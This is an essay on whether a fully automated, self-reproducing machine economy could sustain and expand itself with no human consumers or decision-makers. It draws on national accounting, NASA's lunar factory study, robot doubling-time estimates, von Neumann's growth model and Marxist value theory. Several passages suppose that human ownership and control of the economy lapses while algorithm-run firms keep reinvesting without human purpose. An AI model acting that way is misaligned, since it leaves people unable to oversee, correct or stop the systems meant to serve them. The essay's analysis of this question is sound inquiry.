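# Could a self-reproducing robotic economy drive its own demand without human goals?

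## The question and the argument for a yes

A self-reproducing robotic economy is a hypothetical economy in which machines dig up raw materials, build more machines out of them and run the companies that do the buying and selling. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, described a miniature version in *Ascended Economy?*, a May 2016 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. One company buys steel to make mining robots, and another buys mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money but will also swap it for the other's if the terms are good enough. The two could keep trading without any outside customers, and Alexander imagined them filling the universe with steel and robots that nobody else wanted. He called such an arrangement a stable loop.

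He labelled the essay speculative and "inspired by" Nick Land, a British philosopher of capitalism and technology whom he was not sure he had understood. He admitted that the real economy is far more complicated than two firms, and that he did not know whether a whole self-sustaining economy could form a closed loop, though he added that one loop would be enough. His main objection was that companies arise to serve people, so a loop would have to form by accident. The story also ignores most of what makes steel hard to produce, such as getting ore of the right grade, energy, furnaces, railways and spare parts. It is not evidence that such an economy could exist, but it isolates the question of whether firms that sell only to other firms can stay in business and expand, or whether the chain of sales must eventually end with a person.

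### Who counts as the final customer

The phrase "final customer" combines two ideas that economists have separate words for. One is about bookkeeping, and the other is about what a purchase is for.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of what a country produces in a period, counts only the value that each firm adds to what it buys from other firms. Macmillan's *Calculating GDP*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a car that sells for $21,500. The carmaker paid $9,000 for steel, and the steelmaker paid $4,200 for iron ore. The ore company therefore added $4,200, the steelmaker $4,800 and the carmaker $12,500, which together equal the price of the car. Adding up all three sales instead would give $34,700, which is too high because the price of the car already includes the steel and the price of the steel already includes the ore.

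The carmaker's spending on steel is intermediate demand, which covers goods that producers use up within the period to make other goods. The household's spending on the car is final demand, which covers goods that producers do not use up in this way. So far the final customer is a person.

Now suppose the steelmaker buys a new mill. Unlike the ore, which is used up in making the steel, the mill will keep rolling steel for years. The United Nations' draft *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the rulebook that statistical offices share, classifies the two purchases differently. A good that a firm expects to use up within the accounting period is intermediate consumption, while a machine or building used in production for more than a year is a fixed asset, and buying it is investment. Investment is part of final demand. Accordingly, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improvements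 to the Producer Price Index* includes construction machinery bought by private firms as an investment among its examples of final-demand goods, along with medicines for personal use.

A final buyer in this sense can be a company with no person anywhere near it. The OECD's *Understanding National Accounts* (2006), an introductory manual, makes the point with pasta. If the only producers are a farmer, a flour mill and a pasta maker, GDP equals what households spend on pasta. Add a firm that builds pasta-making machinery, and GDP equals the pasta plus the machinery. Leaving government and foreign trade aside, the general rule is:

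output = consumption + investment

This is an identity, so it holds by definition, even when consumption is zero. To put invented figures on Alexander's loop, suppose that in one year the steel company sells 100 worth of steel to the robot company and spends the 100 on robots. Total sales are 200. The steel is an intermediate good, so it isn't counted separately in output. The robots last for years, so they count as investment. Output is therefore 100, all of it investment, and consumption is zero.

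That would be a very strange set of accounts by present standards. In the OECD manual's figures for Germany in 2004, consumption by households, non-profit bodies and government came to about 77% of GDP and investment to about 18%, with a trade surplus making up the rest. The manual says national accounts are based on an economic model in which the aim is to maximise household consumption. The system's designers took that aim for granted, but the arithmetic works without it.

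The accounting identity shows only that an economy with no consumers is not a contradiction in terms, not that such an economy could work. Investment in the accounts includes additions to inventories, so if the steel company failed to sell half its steel and left it rusting in a yard, statisticians would still count that steel as investment until somebody wrote it off. The identity therefore can't distinguish a thriving loop from a glut. GDP is also "gross", meaning that it makes no deduction for machines that wear out, so a loop whose new robots only replace worn-out ones has investment every year but never grows.

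Under the United Nations rules, an activity counts as production only if a household or a legal entity, such as a company, controls it and owns what it produces. Fish bred in a fish farm count as production, but fish that breed on the high seas, outside any quota, do not. Alexander's two firms meet this condition because they are companies. Robots that belonged to nobody would not meet it, so the new robots they built would not count toward GDP, however fast they multiplied.

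The other idea in "final customer" is the purpose of a purchase. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), observed that bread satisfies a want directly, whereas a flour mill and an oven satisfy wants only by helping to make bread. Demand for the mill and the oven is derived demand, which exists only because the buyer expects to sell or use what they help to make. Derived demand differs from intermediate demand. In the car example, demand for both the steel and the steel mill is derived, yet the accountant counts the steel as intermediate demand and the mill as final demand. A good counts as final if no producer uses it up this period, even if it isn't what anyone ultimately wanted.

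Marshall concluded from this that consumers' demand is "the ultimate regulator of all demand". A manufacturer buys materials and machines because he expects to profit from them, but in the long run what he can afford to pay for them depends on what consumers will pay for his product, or for whatever it helps to make.

Alexander's loop directly challenges that sentence. In the loop, demand for steel derives from demand for robots, which in turn derives from demand for steel. Every demand is derived, and none derives from demand for a consumer good such as bread. In these passages Marshall gives no argument that a chain of derived demands cannot run in a circle. He was describing an economy in which the chains did end in consumer goods such as bread, ale and houses, and he had no reason to consider any other kind. Still, he identifies the difficulty. A buyer who pays for a robot must expect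 something from it, and if he can expect only steel that is good only for making more robots, it is not obvious why he would buy it.

### Three meanings of "without human goals"

People who discuss this possibility often confuse three claims: that no person consumes the output, that no person makes the decisions, and that no human purpose gave rise to the activity. Some familiar cases show how one of these can be true when another is false.

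An economy could have no consumption and still be guided by human goals. A pension fund whose members are all in their twenties, for example, collects contributions for several decades, pays out almost nothing, and puts its money into mills, machines and company shares. Nobody consumes the returns in that time, but trustees make the decisions, and the fund exists so that its members can live comfortably when they are old. An entire economy could work this way, perhaps for a long time, if its owners kept choosing to reinvest everything.

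In his Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander imagines a saver sending money to an automated investment fund and getting more back a couple of years later, with no human involved in between. The saver still wanted the money, and will presumably spend it on something. (Alexander also mentions the DAO, a leaderless fund of that period, but it is a weaker case because its members voted on where the money went.) Replacing every manager in the world with software would therefore not by itself produce an economy without human goals, and it might produce one that served its owners better.

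Nobody consumes the copies of a computer virus, and once it is released, nobody decides where it spreads next. Somebody wrote it for a purpose, such as stealing passwords or showing off, but it would keep spreading even if its author lost interest or died. The origin of a system is therefore a poor guide to what it will go on doing.

An example with no purpose behind it at all is harder to find. Alexander's nearest example is a pair of bidding programs that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Each program presumably had a sensible commercial purpose, but nobody intended the result and it was no use to anyone. A stable loop that formed by accident would be the same kind of event on a much larger scale, though an absurd price is easy to correct once somebody notices it.

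The claim about consumption defines a machine-only economy, in which machines do all the work and no output goes to human consumption. The claim about decisions matters for whether people could change their minds and stop such an economy. The claim about origins matters least for whether the economy could last, but it matters a good deal for how one might begin.

### The argument in five premises

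The case for answering yes needs five things to be true:

1. Machines can reproduce the whole stock of machines.
2. Further production can absorb what the machines make.
3. Something keeps choosing to invest.
4. Human ownership and control can lapse.
5. Competition does not restore service to people.

If all five hold, an economy could keep going and growing with no human consumer and no human in charge. Nothing in the list makes this likely, and Alexander doubted it would happen, because he expected superintelligent AI to arrive too suddenly for an economy to grow up around it.

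His own argument starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, everyone involved has their own reasons for taking part. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery designs, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each replacement makes sense if the aim is profit. A venture capital fund run by an algorithm takes over the shares. Finally, the mother stops being a customer too, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials.

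The story is persuasive partly because each change is small and partly because it follows one company. A company that replaces its workers with robots can buy the robots from another company, but the economy as a whole has no outside supplier. Its machines have to make the robots, the chips inside them, the equipment that makes the chips, and the power stations that run it all. If any step still needs human workers, they can demand wages, and some output has to go to whatever they spend those wages on. The argument therefore requires the *whole* stock of machines to be reproducible by machines, which is a far stronger claim than that robots can do most jobs.

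A battery maker can obviously survive by selling only to haulage companies. It is less obvious that every firm could survive by selling only to other firms, because the economy would have to produce batteries, trucks, ore and steel in roughly the right proportions year after year. If it made too many trucks and mined too little ore, trucks would stand idle. A defender of the loop can reply that building more machines uses output, so an economy that turns everything it makes into more capacity could, in theory, absorb it all.

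For such an economy to work in practice, somebody or something has to place the orders. Marshall's manufacturer invests because he expects a profit, and he wants the profit because he can spend it. Alexander describes banks run by algorithms lending to companies run by algorithms, which explains who would pay but not why they would keep paying. Although the software does not have to want anything in the way that people do, the argument requires it to have a rule, a target or an inherited instruction that keeps it buying even when there is no prospect of a consumer and the returns look pointless.

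The algorithm-run fund that buys the battery company does not remove people either, as long as the fund has human investors. Alexander thought that humans ought to remain the shareholders of last resort, and while they do, they can in principle take the profits out and have the factories make something they would enjoy. The argument works only if human claims on the profits disappear or become unenforceable, and automating the work does not make that happen.

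If they do disappear, the market would not necessarily bring people back. Firms make money by giving customers what they want, but only if those customers can pay. If machine-run companies hold nearly all the money, a firm that sells to them will outsell a firm that sells to people, and any company that supports people out of its earnings bears a cost that its rivals avoid. The premise requires only that competition fails to let people back in, which is a weaker claim than that competition drives them out.

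## Can machines make all the machines they need?

Whether a machine can reproduce depends on how much it is given to start with. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, gives the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse to complete another robot just like it. The first robot has then reproduced, but only because somebody else built nearly all of the second.

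John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who first studied the problem seriously, imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones into a second machine. Then it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. The copying step removes an old objection, that a self-reproducing machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. The machine only needs to follow the tape and copy it, not understand it. A machine can therefore build its own duplicate without contradiction, but von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts and doesn't have to make them.

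### Why 95% is not nearly enough

Material closure is the share of a machine system's parts, materials and energy that it can make without outside supply. Von Neumann's machine does all of its own assembly but has a material closure of zero. At 100%, a system would dig its own ore, generate its own power, and make all its parts and the tools for making them. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, an engineering paper on lunar factories, treats making those tools as part of the same requirement.

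A closure of 95% sounds almost complete. Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 95 tons of a copy of itself and has to import the other 5, and suppose it could double in size every year. It needs 5 tons of imports in the first year, 10 in the second and 5,120 in the eleventh. If the supplier can only ever send 5 tons a year, the factory adds 100 tons a year and no more, however much idle capacity it has. If the supplier's shipments grow by 3% a year, the factory's growth will eventually fall to 3% a year as well. Ignoring the replacement of worn-out machines, the rule is:

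new machinery per year = imports per year ÷ (1 − closure)

At 95% closure, a ton of imports supports 20 tons of new machinery, and at 99% it supports 100 tons. Going from 95% to 99% allows a little more than two extra doublings from the same imports, which would help anyone who wanted a big factory on the Moon. But the factory would still depend on its supplier, because imports would have to grow as fast as the factory does.

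The answer also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Earth's industry as a whole imports nothing from other planets, so its machines, operated by people, already make all the machines there are. Freitas and Gilbreath report this as the plainest evidence that complete closure is possible. But they also require a self-reproducing system to handle its own matter, supply its own energy, and command and control the whole process. Earth's industry meets the command and control requirement only because people do the commanding and much of the handling, so the difficulty on Earth is replacing those people rather than getting parts, which is the difficulty on the Moon.

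### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team set out to design a factory that could eventually do without imports. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and take a year to set itself up. Paving robots would melt the soil into slabs of basalt, and mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the site. Under a roof of solar cells, the factory would extract chemicals, form parts and assemble machines. The finished seed would be a disc 120 metres across and could make 100 tons of its own components each year, enough for one copy.

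The team chose both numbers in advance. It picked 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much, and partly because it fell between the figures in earlier proposals. It took one year as a "strawman" replication time, then checked whether a seed of about 100 tons could replicate that quickly. Its estimates of the seed's mass ranged from 63 to 146 tons, and its estimates of the power required ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The team regarded this as tentative support for the design and described its figures as crude, which seems fair, since the highest power estimate is more than twenty times the lowest.

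The growth figures depend on the assumption that a factory takes one year to copy itself. With one copy per factory per year, output reaches 51,200 tons a year after ten working years. The report's larger figure of about a million tons requires all the existing machines to be used to build each new copy, so that each one starts contributing sooner.

The report also mentions a closure of 90 to 96%, which comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing and is not an estimate for the lunar factory. The equipment in those studies made particular products and did not replicate. Engineers called the remaining 4 to 10% "vitamin parts". These might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are very hard to make but light enough to ship.

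For its own design, the team calculated only how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every chemical element in its machinery. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the lunar factory, which uses 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms. In every case, 14 kilograms or less is enough for over 90% closure. They concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and ship the rest from Earth.

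Even full closure in this sense would only mean that the soil contained the right elements, such as enough silicon for a processor, not that the factory could make the processor. Filling a gap in the parts list usually means adding a machine, and the factory may not be able to make some of that machine's parts either. The list stops growing only if each part on it requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If the average is a half, a list of 10,000 parts grows to 20,000. If it is nine-tenths, the list grows to 100,000, and if it is one or more, the list never ends. The team wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

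The team was also open to keeping people involved. In its report, it considered having operators on Earth steer the machines by remote control, and it conceded that a factory with no one on site might be uneconomical because somebody has to deal with unforeseen faults.

### How fast the stock could double

Most of the equipment is already on Earth, so nobody has to launch a seed set of machines. People have tried to estimate the doubling time, which is how long the stock of machines would take to double if machines did all the work. A stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, and one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, a pace that would roughly triple it in a decade.

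In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the think tank Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that self-replicating robots would initially take about a year to double in number. They assume today's physical technology, plus AI that is cheap, abundant and as good at controlling robots as people are at controlling their bodies.

Their preferred method is to estimate how long a factory takes to produce its own value. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, but the ratio is the same), which suggests a doubling time of about two years. It could be longer because factories are slow to build and human labour accounts for very roughly half of the costs. It could also be shorter because automated factories could run day and night. They think better management by AI might shorten it by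 a factor of two to four, and they settle on a year or less.

Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and matched a very productive worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But for factory space, the $100,000 includes only rent on what already exists. A rapidly growing stock of robots would soon need new factories, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Excluding the cost of human mental work shortens it to about one year.

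The note describes itself as rough, and its summaries do not quite agree. The main text puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". The factory method counts the machines inside factories but not the mines and power stations that supply them. It also doesn't account for how much of manufacturers' output is food, medicine and other things that can't be used to build a factory.

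Davidson and Hadshar also suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to weeks or days, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. But a rat eats grain, which is full of complex molecules that other organisms have already made. The rat is therefore closer to von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts than to a factory that starts with rock.

### Mines, power, building time and chips

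In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, counts the suppliers in a better way. He starts with the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He then adds the machinery and buildings each industry needs, replaces the workers with robots and computers, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if nobody consumed anything. (Whether such growth makes economic sense is a separate question.) In his calculation, machinery rises from about 1% of output to 17%.

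With plants running around the clock, as in wartime, he gets a doubling time of just under a year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with his growth rates converted into doubling times in years.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Expected cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 1.5 years |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years |
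| Solar power with four hours of battery storage replaces fossil fuels | 1.5 years |
| Factories take about four years to build | 1.4 years |
| Oil, gas and ores all need ten times as much equipment to extract | 2.2 years |

With moderate allowances for mining, energy and building time together, the estimate is 1.2 years. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows firms to choose different production methods, including some from as far back as 1947, and its central estimate drops to between four and eight months.

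Binder's results and those of Davidson and Hadshar are not independent. They thank Binder for suggesting the factory method, and he thanks Davidson for comments. Still, the input-output tables are enough to answer the common objection that some ordinary shortage would halt growth immediately. Copper is the hardest case among the major metals. Average ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and Binder expects around 0.15% by the time the economy is ten times its present size. At about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock instead of in separate grains that a mill can sort out, and extracting it might take a hundred times as much energy or more. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining is only about 1% of output. The ore estimates come from an appendix that Binder says he wrote with heavy help from AI, so they deserve some caution.

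Energy is a more serious constraint. Binder estimates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little to make solar power reliable. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive, so the solar figure in the table is too optimistic.

The best criticism came from another reader, who thought doubling the production of cutting-edge semiconductors every year could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is extraordinarily complex, its equipment takes a long time to deliver, and extra money may not speed it up much. Binder replied that chips need only a small fraction of the economy's capital, but admitted that he had not investigated in detail and that one of his larger sectors might contain a hidden bottleneck.

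His reply shows that chips would be affordable, but not that anyone could make enough of them. Vitamin parts, the ones a lunar factory can't make for itself, are also a small fraction of the factory. An input-output table records what an industry bought in a given year, and the calculation assumes that twice the inputs will give twice the output. That assumption is reasonable for concrete but much less safe for the equipment that prints a chip's finest features, where the scarce input may be experience rather than steel. A third reader pointed out that it would be easier to scale up production of older kinds of chip, which would help if robots can manage with them. Nobody knows whether they can, since Binder's source for the computing power needed to match a human brain gives a range spanning four orders of magnitude.

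All of these figures also assume that machines can do the work. According to the introduction to a Forethought podcast interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum, his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but are very little help in judging how likely it is. That seems right, because they are good evidence that a fully automated economy could grow quickly but no evidence that one is coming.

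### How much of the loop machines close today

Using robots to make robots is an old idea. In 1980 Fujitsu Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, announced a plant in which robots would build other robots with "only 100 supervisory personnel", according to Freitas and Zachary. The company hoped to reach $300 million of annual output within five years with a staff of 200, less than a tenth of the usual number. Those were plans, but the same paper describes a production line already running at Ingersoll-Rand, an American machinery company. A central computer directed six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran each shift, doing work that would otherwise have taken about thirty operators.

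So machine tools already needed fewer people to tend them half a century ago, at least in favourable cases. The remaining work was harder to automate because factory robots could neither see nor think, and engineers had to program every movement in advance. AI is starting to change that. Binder reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026) that robots trained on recordings of human operators can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These demonstrations are impressive, but installing a furnace or finding out why a production line has stopped is much harder. Binder also says that today's economy has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools for making more, so even if AI could do all human work tomorrow, total production would take several years to double.

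The starting point is fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made as of 2025, by Davidson and Hadshar's count, and nearly all of those are for greeting customers or keeping people company. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, but a cheap body is only useful in a factory if something can control it well enough to do the job.

Mining and chip making are further along in some ways. Large mines already use driverless trucks to haul ore, and chip plants move wafers between machines automatically. Both practices are routine in commercial production, but people still build the sites, install and repair the equipment, and step in when something unusual happens.

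AI's share in building AI has risen much faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating. Humans also supervise the work. The figure covers only research and software, so even if it reached 100%, someone else would still have to build the chips, power stations and data centres.

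People are still needed to build, equip and maintain plants, deal with faults, make the most advanced chip-making equipment and supervise research. Binder argues that gaps like these matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that somebody would probably have automated the last task by then.

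This is the same calculation as for 95% closure, with workers in place of imported parts. The calculation is correct, but it treats workers as interchangeable, and a former accountant can't service a chip-making machine without years of training. Twentyfold growth is also just a little over four doublings, so at one doubling a year the reserve of workers would last about four years. If some task still couldn't be automated by then, the economy could grow no faster than the supply of people able to do it, and those people could charge a lot.

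## Can an economy grow if nobody consumes?

Binder's doubling times assume that nobody consumes and all output goes into further production. A natural objection is that such an economy would accumulate unwanted goods, since somebody must eventually want what it produces. John von Neumann, who also devised the self-copying machine in a sea of parts, worked out the mathematics of this kind of growth. He presented his model at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German in 1937.

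### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945, English translation) describes an economy that makes goods mainly from one another. Each method of production is like a recipe that uses up certain amounts of some goods at the start of a period and yields certain amounts of others at the end. The recipes can form a loop in which two goods help make each other, as steel and robots do in Alexander's example. The model also covers machines that last for several years, because von Neumann treated a worn machine as a different good from a new one. For example, a recipe can take in a new furnace and yield some steel and a one-year-old furnace.

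In von Neumann's model, workers appear only through the food and other necessities they consume, which count as inputs just as coal does. Owners reinvest everything left over. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, use the economist Kelvin Lancaster's description of these owners as "mere investing machines". Von Neumann wasn't writing about robots, but his model would describe a machine-only economy if the workers' necessities were simply replaced with the robots' electricity.

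He also assumed that returns are constant, so doubling every input doubles every output, and that natural resources and labour can expand without limit. He then looked for balanced growth, in which every good increases at the same rate, and asked which recipes firms would use, how fast the economy would grow, and what prices and interest rate would go with it.

### The steel and robot companies in numbers

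An invented example with two goods is enough to show how this works. Making a tonne of steel uses up 0.1 robot, and making a robot uses up 4 tonnes of steel and 0.3 robot. To keep the sums simple, robots wear out after exactly one year.

The economy starts the year with 80 robots and 400 tonnes of steel. The steel company uses up 50 of the robots and makes 500 tonnes of steel. The robot company uses up the other 30 robots and all 400 tonnes, and makes 100 robots. So the economy ends the year with 100 robots and 500 tonnes, which is 25% more of each, and it can do the same again on a larger scale. This growth doesn't need a consumer, because next year's production uses up the extra 20 robots and 100 tonnes.

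The two companies also need a trading price, and 8 tonnes of steel per robot suits them both. At that price, the steel company uses up robots worth 400 tonnes of steel to make 500 tonnes. The robot company uses up 400 tonnes of steel, plus robots worth another 240 tonnes, to make robots worth 800 tonnes. Each earns a 25% profit on what it used up.

The profit rate matches the growth rate because, as von Neumann proved, the highest growth rate the economy can technically achieve equals the lowest interest rate at which no firm can earn more than its interest. The table applies three rates to the steel and robot companies.

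| Rate | Tonnes of steel per robot in stock that allow this growth | Robot prices, in tonnes of steel, at which neither company beats this interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 to 5.33 | none |
| 25% | exactly 5 | exactly 8 |
| 30% | none | 7.69 to 8.52 |

Growth of 30% is impossible because the economy would need at least 5.2 tonnes of steel per robot to make enough robots, but with more than 4.69 tonnes per robot it would have too few robots to make enough steel. An interest rate of 20% can't last either. The steel company would earn a return above 20% whenever a robot cost less than 8.33 tonnes of steel, and the robot company would do so whenever a robot cost more than 7.5 tonnes. At any price, at least one of them would want to borrow more and expand, which would push the rate up.

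With two goods, this takes only school algebra. Von Neumann proved that a solution exists for any number of goods and recipes. Some goods may come out in larger quantities than production can use, but this needn't stop the rest of the economy from growing. If steelmaking also produced more slag than anybody could use, the price of slag would be zero, and growth would continue as long as firms could dump it. But von Neumann did not prove that growth is always positive. If the recipes use up more than they make, the best possible growth factor is below one and the economy shrinks.

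He also did not show that an economy with the wrong proportions would reach the right ones. Suppose the loop starts with 80 robots and 410 tonnes of steel, only 10 tonnes too many, and the companies use everything they have every year. They make slightly too many robots in the first year, then too much steel in the second, and the swings get bigger until, in the ninth year, the plan would require a negative amount of steel. The companies can easily prevent this by leaving the extra 10 tonnes unused, and growth is then 25% a year. With millions of goods, it would be much harder to know what to leave unused.

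Consumption does affect the growth rate, but in the opposite direction from what the objection suggests. Suppose people take half of the surplus, using 10 robots as butlers and 50 tonnes of steel for garden furniture. That leaves 90 robots and 450 tonnes for the next year's production, so growth falls to 12.5%, though the companies still earn 25%. The rule is:

growth rate = profit rate × share of profit reinvested

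If people consumed the whole surplus, growth would stop. The arithmetic therefore supports the premise that further production can absorb the machines' output, as long as the surplus is reinvested and the other assumptions hold. It does not establish whether firms would choose to reinvest.

### Can there be profit without workers?

A follower of Karl Marx could accept all the physical quantities in the example and still deny that the companies make a profit. In Marx's labour theory of value, the value of a good comes from the human labour needed to make it. A machine only passes on the value of the labour that went into building it. Profit comes from surplus value, the difference between the value workers create and the wages they receive, so companies without workers can't make a profit.

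*The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an essay in the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, still defends this view. It concedes that the claim looks absurd at first, now that machines are becoming so capable, but objects to the assumption that making more things and accumulating capital are the same process.

Vladimir Dmitriev, a Russian economist, had answered the objection in 1898, in an essay that appears in English in *Economic Essays on Value, Competition and Utility*. He imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines, and nobody works. He argued that profit could still be positive, because it depends on whether production yields more goods than it uses up. The steel and robot companies, which employ nobody and earn 25%, are an example.

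Steedman's *Robots and Capitalism* makes the same point against Tessa Morris-Suzuki, who had argued that if factories became fully automatic, profits would have to come from the people designing new software. His example has three industries, which make software, hardware and a consumer good. At first only the software industry employs anyone, wages are half of the economy's net product, and the rate of profit is 13.31%. When he automates the software industry too, surplus value falls to zero because nobody works, and the rate of profit rises to 31.73% because there are no wages to pay. This shows that profit can exist without workers. But Steedman's economy still produces something for its owners to consume, so it doesn't show that profit can exist in Alexander's loop, which has no workers or consumers.

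The distinction Cosmonaut draws reflects a sensible worry that a company can double its output and be no richer if the price halves. But that can't happen to both companies in the loop at once. If robots become cheaper in terms of steel, the steel company's costs fall, and if they become more expensive, the robot company's revenue rises. At any price other than 8 tonnes of steel, one of the two earns more than 25%. If the money prices of steel and robots both halved, both companies' costs would halve too.

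Other defenders of Marx concede more. In *Sraffa/von neumann and falling rate of profit*, a mailing-list exchange, one participant saw no reason why a fully automated economy should lack profits. He thought that without human labour the labour theory "simply does not apply". This defends the theory but gives up the objection. Even if we declined to call the return "profit" because there were no workers to exploit, the economy would still have the extra 20 robots.

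### What happens to labour's share

In Dmitriev's example, the workers have already gone. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies how an economy might reach that point. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines need as part of compute.

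Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, can stay as it is while everything else expands. His main result is that compute eventually does enough work to remove every bottleneck, though people may keep working alongside it.

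Before that point, people and computers each limit what the other can achieve. If the number of engineers is fixed, additional computers become less and less useful. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth whatever compute it would take to replace them, so the contributions of people and computers simply add up. Leaving aside supplementary work that only people do, which has a ceiling on its value, the formula is:

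output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replace all workers)

Here A is the output from one unit of compute. Output is linear in compute, meaning that each additional unit adds the same amount no matter how many there already are, and a fixed human population no longer slows growth.

Labour's share of income then falls toward zero even if wages don't. Suppose replacing the whole workforce would take 100 units of compute. If the economy has 100 units, labour earns half of all income. With 900 units it earns 10%, and with 9,900 it earns 1%. Total wages are the same in all three cases, but total income is 50 times higher in the last than in the first. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI arrived, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

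This describes the long run, which on his figures is some way off. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, and that of one human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all the computers, so computing capacity would have to double at least 13 times to match them.

Restrepo shows that a shortage of people need not stop growth, but he assumes that compute grows and doesn't model the factories that a self-reproducing economy would need to make it. Von Neumann shows how this year's output can become next year's inputs. Neither result determines what people would consume, since someone who earns no wages may still own some of the compute.

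### When ore, land or energy runs short

Von Neumann's assumption of unlimited natural resources is the least realistic part of his model. As Kurz and Salvadori point out, he assumed that there is always more land and ore, not that production needs none. The English economist David Ricardo considered the same possibility in an 1814 letter, writing that profits would never fall if Britain could "tack a piece of fresh fertile land to our Island" each time its capital grew. Because Britain couldn't, feeding a larger workforce meant farming worse land, which made food more expensive, raised wages and lowered profits.

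Robots need metal and energy, and companies usually mine the easiest deposits first. Suppose the ore gets poorer and the mines deeper, so that a tonne of steel uses up 0.15 robot instead of 0.1. Growth and profit both drop from 25% to about 6.5%. At 0.175 robot per tonne, both reach zero and the economy can only just replace what it wears out, and above that it shrinks.

Better technology can postpone this, as Ricardo recognised in the case of farming. Companies could recycle old robots or find a way to use less steel. In Restrepo's second model, AI does scientific research as well as production. If compute grows by 20% a year and ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate, research might add 10 percentage points to output growth. But that model also has no fixed resource, so we can't use it to predict whether research would keep ahead of depletion.

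Growth this fast would also reach even a very high limit fairly soon. To show that compute has plenty of room to grow, Restrepo cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second. That is 10³³ times his figure for today, but compute would get there in only about 110 years if it doubled every year.

A fixed supply of ore stops growth much more abruptly than a worsening one. Suppose the mines can never provide ore for more than 1,000 tonnes of steel a year. The loop makes 500 tonnes in its first year and 977 in its fourth, but another year of 25% growth would require 1,221 tonnes. At 1,000 tonnes of steel and 200 robots a year, it uses up 800 tonnes and 160 robots, leaving a surplus of 200 tonnes and 40 robots. In earlier years the surplus went into expansion. Now there is no ore for additional robots to work on, so net investment (investment beyond replacing worn-out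 machines) has to fall to zero, leaving aside any unsold stock.

Somebody could consume the surplus, or the companies could waste it by leaving robots idle and letting steel rust. They could also try not to produce it, but then the loop would dwindle to nothing. If each company makes only enough to replace what the two of them used up, output falls to 800 tonnes of steel and 160 robots. Making that smaller amount uses up only 640 tonnes and 128 robots, so orders fall by another 20% the next year, and they keep falling. The loop can do without consumers while it grows, because expansion uses up the surplus, but to stay the same size it needs some other use for the surplus, even a pointless one.

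The mine owner is well placed to decide what that use will be. When there are more machines than the ore can keep busy, steelmakers bid against one another for ore. If they keep bidding until they only break even, a robot costs 5.71 tonnes of steel, and the robots that go into a tonne of steel cost 0.57 tonnes. The mine owner can charge the remaining 0.43 tonnes as rent. On 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, the rent is about 429 tonnes, which is the value of the entire surplus.

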